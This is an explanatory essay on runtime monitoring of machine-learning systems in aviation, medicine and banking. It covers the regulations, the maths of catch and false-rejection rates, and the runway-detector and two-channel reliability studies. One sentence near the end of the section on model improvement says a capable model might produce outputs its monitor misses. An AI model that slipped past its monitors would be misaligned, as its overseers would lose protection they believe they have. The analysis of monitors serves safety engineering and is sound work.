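The AI Act leaves most of the rules for aircraft to aviation law. EASA has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, the guidance covers runtime monitoring of the model's input, output and internal representation of the situation. An airline that can access the model only through an interface needs the supplier's help to monitor the internal representation.

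The paper also gives the safety target for large aircraft, which is at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. No airline could confirm such a low rate by watching one detector in service, so monitoring supplements the evidence from design and testing but cannot replace it. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications and guidance on AI trustworthiness, a step from discussion papers towards rules.

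Aviation law largely prevents silent updates. A supplier must get approval for a change to certified equipment, or approve the change itself under procedures that EASA has accepted. If the detector endangers a flight, the airline must report the occurrence, generally within 72 hours. EASA can then issue an airworthiness directive requiring every airline to repair the equipment or stop using it.

#### Medical devices

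The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives manufacturers most of the responsibility for monitoring. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices plan how they will monitor performance after release. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, normally within 30 days. A hospital has ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused.

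These reports depend on someone connecting the harm with the device. If an eye-screening system misses a patient's disease, the record shows a normal result, and the patient may lose their sight years later and be treated at another clinic. Incident reports are therefore likely to miss many of the errors that checking a labelled sample would reveal. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

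The FDA handles updates through a predetermined change control plan. Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain its screening system for a new camera. Before release, it submits:

1. a description of the planned change
2. the data, tests and minimum results it will use to decide whether the new version is good enough
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises the plan and the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. The authorisation does not cover a version that fails or a change that goes beyond the plan. The FDA recommends telling users about such updates, which gives clinics a chance to repeat their own tests.

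#### Banking

US banking regulators put responsibility for monitoring a model on the bank that uses it. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk that shaped how banks monitor models of all kinds. They told banks to check that a model was working as intended, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and have people independent of its developers challenge it. If results fell outside acceptable limits, the bank was to investigate and, where necessary, adjust or rebuild the model.

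The 2011 guidance applied the same principles to bought models whose workings the vendor kept secret. A bank was expected to ask the vendor for test results, compare the model's predictions with its own customers' outcomes, and plan for the vendor withdrawing the model. This approach suits a bank well because it has the outcome data, even though it can't see how the model works. Regulators revised the guidance in 2026, so a bank needs to check the new text before relying on these expectations.

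Rules of this kind work through supervision more than through incident reports. Examiners can question a bank about a badly monitored model before it causes a loss. This is useful for the lender's credit model because wrongly rejecting an applicant rarely leads to an incident report.

### Whether organisations do this

Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. These figures are self-reported, and one local test is much less than continuous monitoring. Even so, 39% of the hospitals that used models did not report testing accuracy on their own data, which is how the problem with Epic's sepsis model was found at Michigan.

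For other sectors, the evidence is mostly about obstacles. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, the most common difficulty was tracing a fault to its origin, which 31 of 94 sources reported. Another 30 reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, but only 10 suggested remedies for these. The remedies were mostly simpler dashboards, which don't settle who is allowed to switch a model off, and written procedures.

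Organisations also tend to monitor only parts of their systems. Naveed and colleagues distinguish five layers: data preparation, the model, any agent built on it, the computers that run it, and the business process that uses the results. None of their sources covered all five, and only eight covered four. Some systems have no agent, so four layers may be complete coverage for them. But an operator that monitors only the model can easily miss problems in the business process, such as misfiled letters reaching the wrong department.

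The evidence on monitoring is least certain for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that covered it, 33 were websites for monitoring tools. One vendor claimed that more than 4,000 teams used its product, and another that it had monitored over 10 billion model outputs. These figures suggest that many organisations now collect monitoring data, but they do not show how often an alarm leads anyone to correct a fault.

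## How far monitoring can make up for an unreliable model

However well an operator organises its monitoring, the monitor can only accept or reject what the model produces. Three numbers determine how much this helps:

- e, the share of the model's outputs that are wrong
- d, the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects
- f, the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects

### The odds that an accepted output is wrong

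Out of all cases, the system accepts a wrong output in e(1 − d) and a correct one in (1 − e)(1 − f). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted output is wrong:

accepted odds = [e ÷ (1 − e)] × [(1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)]

The first bracket is the model's original odds of error, and the second is the monitor's effect on them.

Suppose the model is wrong in 20% of cases, so the odds of an error are 1 to 4. A monitor that catches 80% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct outputs multiplies those odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, which brings them to 1 to 18. About 5% of the accepted outputs are then wrong, and coverage is 76%. A model that was wrong in 5% of cases would have about the same error rate with no monitor, and the operator could use all of its outputs.

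If a monitor rejects outputs at random, d equals f and the odds stay the same. If d is smaller than f, the accepted outputs are worse than the model's average, as happened when the box monitor checked noisy runway images.

The table shows the accepted error rate for monitors that reject 10% of correct outputs.

| Model's error rate | Monitor catches 50% of errors | Catches 80% | Catches 95% | Catches 99% |
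|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.2% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.29% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.006% | 0.001% |

The monitor has to catch 96.4% of the 20% model's errors to bring the accepted error rate down to 1%, and 99.6% to bring it down to 0.1%. False rejections hardly affect the accepted error rate. In the first example, removing them all would lower it only from 5.3% to 4.8%, but would raise coverage from 76% to 84%.

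### Monitoring a model that is rarely wrong

On a good model, nearly all of the same monitor's rejections are mistaken. Suppose the model handles 100,000 cases and gets 0.1% of them wrong. The monitor catches 80 of the 100 errors but also rejects 9,990 of the 99,900 correct outputs, so only 80 of its 10,070 rejections, or 0.8%, are justified.

The monitor makes about 126 rejections for each error it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 126 times as bad as a rejection. With the 20% model, it makes 1.5 rejections per prevented error. An airline may well accept 126, since a crash is vastly worse than a second approach. The bank should not, because an error costs it only ten times as much as a review (£20 against £2).

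The fallback can also add errors. If clerks take over the 10,070 rejected letters and misfile 2% of them, they make about 201 errors. Adding the 20 errors that the monitor missed gives 221, compared with 100 if the bank had used the model alone. For the 20% model, the same clerks and monitor would reduce the errors from 20,000 to about 4,500. In general, handing over the rejected cases helps only if the fallback makes fewer errors on them than the model would have.

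### Three monitors on the runway detector

The experiment by Dario and colleagues gives examples of real values of d and f. On the 2,212 ordinary test pictures, each with one runway, their detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its rectangles were correct. It was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures.

They then added three monitors in series. The ODD monitor checks the landing cone, the OOD monitor checks the four picture properties, and the OMS monitor fits boxes around the network's activations. The table's first three columns of figures come from the experiment, and the last three are calculated from those results.

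| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Hazard if rejecting as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% | 0.202 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.161 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% | 0.163 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% | 0.181 |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 65.1% | 19.5% | 0.132 |
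| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72.3% | 17.6% | 0.146 |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 72.7% | 18.0% | 0.147 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% | 0.120 |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. Their availability cost was 0.311, meaning that they rejected 31% of all pictures even though the detector was right about them. Rejecting the same total share of pictures at random would have cut the hazard to about 0.12. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the detector less, and the error rate among accepted pictures falls only from 20.2% to about 17.7%. In terms of the odds formula, the monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct outputs.

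This is partly because the detector worked almost as well outside the landing cone as inside it. About a fifth of the test pictures were outside the cone, and the detector was wrong on 22% of those, compared with 19.6% of the pictures inside. Enforcing the cone as an operating condition therefore removed few errors.

The OOD monitor added nothing useful to the other two on these pictures. It rejected a further 13.1% of pictures, but the detector was wrong on 17.6% of those, the same error rate as on the accepted ones. Without this monitor, an airline could have used the detector on more pictures at the same error rate.

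Dario and colleagues describe the three types of monitor as complementary because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The separate gains add up to 0.127, and the combined gain was 0.097. If each monitor caught errors independently of the others, the combined gain would be about 0.102. The figures are therefore consistent with monitors that catch errors largely independently, but they are weaker evidence that each monitor finds its own kind of error.

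Dario and colleagues chose these simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and they conclude that the system would be available too little of the time for safety-critical use. The monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on missed people did much better at its own task, so the runway figures are not an upper limit on how well monitors can work. They do show that a monitor can halve the hazard while hardly improving what the system accepts.

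### Zero hazard on noisy pictures

Residual hazard alone can be even more misleading. Dario and colleagues added electronic noise to the test pictures at three levels, and the OOD monitor then gave these results:

| Noise | Detector wrong | Wrong and rejected | Right and rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
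| Heavy | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 100% |

The residual hazard was zero at every level because the monitor rejected almost every picture. With light noise, the detector was still right about two-thirds of the time, but the system accepted only about four of 2,212 pictures, which is nearly the same as switching the detector off.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for pictures damaged in this way because such damage is rare in practice. That is reasonable for a camera that fails once in a thousand flights. It would be a serious problem for an airline whose cameras all become slightly noisy with age, because the noise would disable the detector on every approach.

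Medium frosted blur had the opposite result. The OOD and OMS monitors together rejected about a third of the pictures and reduced the hazard from 0.386 to 0.275. But the error rate among the accepted pictures rose from 38.6% to 40.8%, so rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have been slightly better. An operator who looked only at the hazard would have wrongly concluded that the monitors had worked.

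### When two small probabilities can be multiplied

Engineers can make much stronger claims about a different kind of checker, a very simple one. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies systems with one complex channel and one very simple one. The work grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, while its secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Either can shut down the reactor.

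Multiplying the two channels' failure rates can understate how often both fail together, because both may fail on the same difficult emergencies. Experiments have shown this tendency in independently written programs. If each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 emergencies, multiplication gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. But suppose 90% of emergencies are easy and neither channel ever fails on them, while each fails on 1% of the hard ones. Each channel still fails on 1 in 1,000 emergencies overall. Even if the failures on hard emergencies are otherwise unrelated, both channels fail together on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the rate obtained by multiplying the overall failure rates.

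Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by asking something else about the simple channel. They ask how likely it is to contain any flaw that could ever cause a critical failure. They call a channel without such a flaw perfect. If p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a given case and p_B is the probability that the simple one is imperfect, then

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

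1. The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, because a perfect channel would have prevented the failure.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the complex one does.
3. The flaw is either there or not, whatever case comes next. Once both probabilities are known, learning that the simple channel has a flaw does not change the chance that the complex one fails on this case. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

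Littlewood and Rushby give an example with p_A = 1 in 1,000 and p_B = 1 in 100, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. They add another 1 in 100,000 for causes that could make both channels fail at once, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, for a total of about 2 in 100,000.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor that checks a complex component and raises an alarm, but with failure rates instead of per-case probabilities. Aviation guidelines already allow a similar pairing, in which only the monitor needs the highest level of assurance.

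### Why a learned monitor does not qualify

Engineers can claim that a checker is probably perfect only if it is simple enough to analyse completely. Littlewood and Rushby expect the evidence to come from extensive testing and, preferably, a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for p_B, the probability that the checker is imperfect. If the checker fails even once in the final tests, the claim no longer holds and engineers have to replace the whole channel.

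A learned monitor fails this test. The three runway monitors missed about half of the detector's errors, so the probability that they are imperfect is 1, and the bound is 0.202 × 1, which is the detector's own error rate. The monitors may still help, but an engineer has to measure by how much because the bound doesn't show it.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below some tiny value ε, and obtain

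P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

where p_B is now the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect. For a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000. This leaves a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. A monitor that misses one error in five, or even one in a hundred, is far from meeting that standard.

The bound is therefore most useful for limits on what an output can cause. Software that refuses refunds above £200 compares two numbers, and engineers can examine every line of it. The bound can also be useful for the Simplex switch if the switch's calculation is simple enough and its sensors are trustworthy. Neither checks whether the model's output is correct, so the bound does not cover errors within the limits.

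A monitor that checks a property perfectly can still cause harm if the property is the wrong one. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor on the Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as its requirements specified.

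### Shared failures

Causes that can make the model and its monitor fail together limit how reliable the pair can be. Littlewood and Rushby note that British nuclear regulators recommend never claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for such common causes. Suppose engineers improve the model and the monitor until p_A and p_B are each 1 in 10,000. Their product is 1 in 100 million, but common causes keep the total probability of failure at about 1 in 100,000, and further work on the monitor would hardly reduce it.

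A model and its monitor can share several things:

| Shared element | How both can fail |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt on one lens hides the runway from the detector and gives the monitor a misleading picture |
| Training data | Neither has examples of runways in snow |
| Position source | Faulty satellite navigation corrupts both the landing calculation and the check on it |
| Requirements | The specification omits a dangerous situation, so nobody builds or tests for it |

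Learned monitors are especially vulnerable to failures caused by sharing inputs or training data with the model they guard. Vardal and colleagues give their monitor the same inputs as the model, which is convenient but makes both depend on the same camera. The operator of a black-box model may not know how much training data the monitor and model share, because the provider keeps its data secret.

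Functional-safety standards, which cover electronic systems whose failure could hurt people, therefore require the monitor to be independent of the model. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies IEC 61508, the general standard, to machine learning. Engineers have to look for and remove any causes that could make the model and the monitor fail together, and any ways a failure of one could spread to the other. They can then treat the model as a component with no safety function. The monitor has to meet the safety level that would otherwise apply to the model, as under the aviation standard for run-time assurance, so engineers need no less evidence than before, but they need it for the monitor instead of the model.

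Morikawa and Matsubara also suggest using three or more models instead of one model and a monitor. The models would have different inputs, or different designs, training data and development teams. This would help only if their errors were independent enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give the example of two object detectors with different cameras, each of which misses 15% of vehicles. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time. If they always miss the same vehicles, the figure is 15%. Fog or darkness could easily push the figure towards 15%.

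According to Bloomfield and colleagues, one reason to doubt a safety argument is too little diversity between a sensor and its guard. They suggest giving the guard a different type of input data, running it on a separate computer, or explicitly accounting for the dependence that remains. An operator without access to a model's internals can still run the guard on a separate computer. The operator can also give the guard a different type of input if, unlike the bank, it has a second source of information about each case.

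Attempts to reduce false alarms can also make a monitor depend on the system it is supposed to check. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but the computer that controlled its movement between tanks could not send commands. An independent device also measured the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and neither counted as failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since the main computers had better data. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended letting the independent device always trigger the warning.

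### A better model can make its monitor less useful

The value of d also depends on the model's errors, so it can change even if the monitor doesn't. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car driven by a neural network. A safety monitor with its own laser sensor could apply the emergency brake.

The researchers saved the network at several stages of its training and ran each version through the same scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the recorded drives with the monitor connected. For drives that had ended in a crash, they let the monitor brake during the last two seconds and counted how many crashes this prevented. Replaying the drives meant that the monitor was tested on exactly the situations the network had created.

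They found that more training could make the monitor less effective. It was even possible for a further round of training to make the network safer by itself but the car as a whole less safe. An invented example shows how:

| | Earlier model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without the monitor | 100 | 40 |
| Crashes the monitor prevents | 90 | 20 |
| Crashes with the monitor | 10 | 20 |
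| Share of crashes prevented | 90% | 50% |

The improved model avoids most of the errors that the monitor handles well, such as driving straight at a parked car, but it makes a new kind of error that the monitor handles badly, such as turning sharply into a pedestrian's path. In a milder case, training removes only errors that the monitor would have caught. The monitor's catch rate then falls, but the number of crashes stays at 10.

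The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. Terrosi and colleagues used a simple car that they stopped training early, and they left out accidents that false alarms might cause. They still conclude firmly that a manufacturer making a safety argument cannot measure the monitor's catch rate once and multiply it by the crash rate of each new model. It has to test the new model and the monitor together. Operators therefore have another reason to measure d again after every update.

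A perfect checker would not have this problem, because it would prevent every failure of the kind it checks for, whichever model caused it. A capable enough model might also produce outputs that its monitor misses, in which case earlier measurements of d would overstate the monitor's protection.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict well

A better monitor could in principle catch the errors discussed so far. A person could usually point to the runway in the picture. Other models predict what will happen to individual people, and much of what determines that may be missing from the data or may not have happened yet.

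Suppose an employment office predicts whether each job seeker will find work within a year. Given everything the office knows, 80% of them have a 60% chance and the other 20% have a 70% chance. The best possible model predicts "yes" for everyone and is wrong 38% of the time. The best possible monitor using the same data accepts only the predictions for the second group, and 30% of those are still wrong. This monitor catches 84% of the errors, but it also rejects 77% of the correct predictions.

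The size of the reliable group has a limit that can be calculated. Researchers often report the share of variation in an outcome that the data can explain, called R². For a yes-or-no outcome that happens half of the time, let q be each person's true chance given the data. Then

R² = average of (q − 0.5)² ÷ 0.25

If R² is 5%, the average of (q − 0.5)² is 0.0125. The operator can accept a group with an error rate of 5% or less only if its members' chances are, on average, at least 0.45 away from 0.5. The average of (q − 0.5)² within the group is then at least 0.45², or 0.2025, so the group can make up at most 0.0125 ÷ 0.2025, or about 6%, of the population. With an R² of 20%, the limit is about 25%. The group can be this large only if everyone outside it has a chance of exactly 0.5.

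Values this low occur in practice. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families, using years of detailed survey data on more than 4,000 families. The best R² was about 20% for two outcomes, school grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other four. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables. This makes it unlikely that a better algorithm would have been enough, though better data might have been.

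As with the chest X-rays, when the outcome is rare, the accepted predictions can have a low error rate even if they identify few of the actual cases. An operator that predicts evictions should therefore check how many evictions the accepted predictions identify.

Sending uncertain cases to a caseworker does not solve the problem either, because the caseworker has the same file and is missing the same information. Human review helps if the caseworker can find out something new, for example by calling the job seeker.

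### Using an interpretable model instead

Some researchers, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argue that operators should avoid black-box models in the first place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she rejects the idea that complex models are necessarily more accurate, particularly when the data consists of meaningful quantities such as age or income. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Three short rules based on age, sex and the number of previous offences are about as accurate.

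Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that offer a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

This argument is strong for a lender, because its data is a table of meaningful quantities and it could compare a bought credit model with a simple one on its own past loans. A short rule list is also easier to check. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that rule lists could be preliminary requirements for a learned component, so that engineers could run standard tests at each rule's boundary. If a rule applies to applicants under 23, for example, they would test ages 22 and 23.

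The argument is weaker for images. Guerin and colleagues write that perception tasks such as pedestrian detection currently have no valid alternative to complex models. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify an answer by comparing parts of a picture with typical examples, so the argument may become stronger. But an engineer would still have to show that such a network finds runways reliably, which readable explanations don't prove.

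Interpretable models can also become outdated as conditions change, so they need monitoring too, and they can't supply missing information. The three rules match COMPAS in accuracy, but both are wrong about many defendants. The court gains rules that a defendant can see and dispute.

### Not predicting at all

A more radical answer is to stop using individual predictions for some decisions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They examine eight real uses, in areas such as criminal justice and child welfare, and describe seven recurring flaws. Two of these are that people's lives are only partly predictable and that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. For instance, knowing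 who will probably miss a court date does not show whether jail or a text-message reminder would work better.

Wang and colleagues want developers to show that their systems avoid these flaws, but do not claim that every such system is illegitimate. They doubt that technical fixes are usually enough. Monitoring is a technical fix that can withhold the least certain predictions, but it doesn't change what the model is meant to predict or the decision that results.

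The main reply is that people also make predictions, often badly. A judge who decides on bail without an algorithm still has to guess whether the defendant will come back. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's and estimated that crime by released defendants could fall by up to 25% with no more people in jail. The estimate comes from past cases and does not show what would happen if courts adopted the model. Still, removing a weak model can make decisions worse if the people who replace it predict less accurately.

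That reply is weaker where decisions can be made without predictions. The employment office could offer training to everyone who asks, use a published rule such as six months without work, or hold a lottery if places are short. To justify its model, the office would have to show that the accepted predictions help more job seekers than these options would, after accounting for the cost of the model, the monitor and the staff who review the remaining cases.
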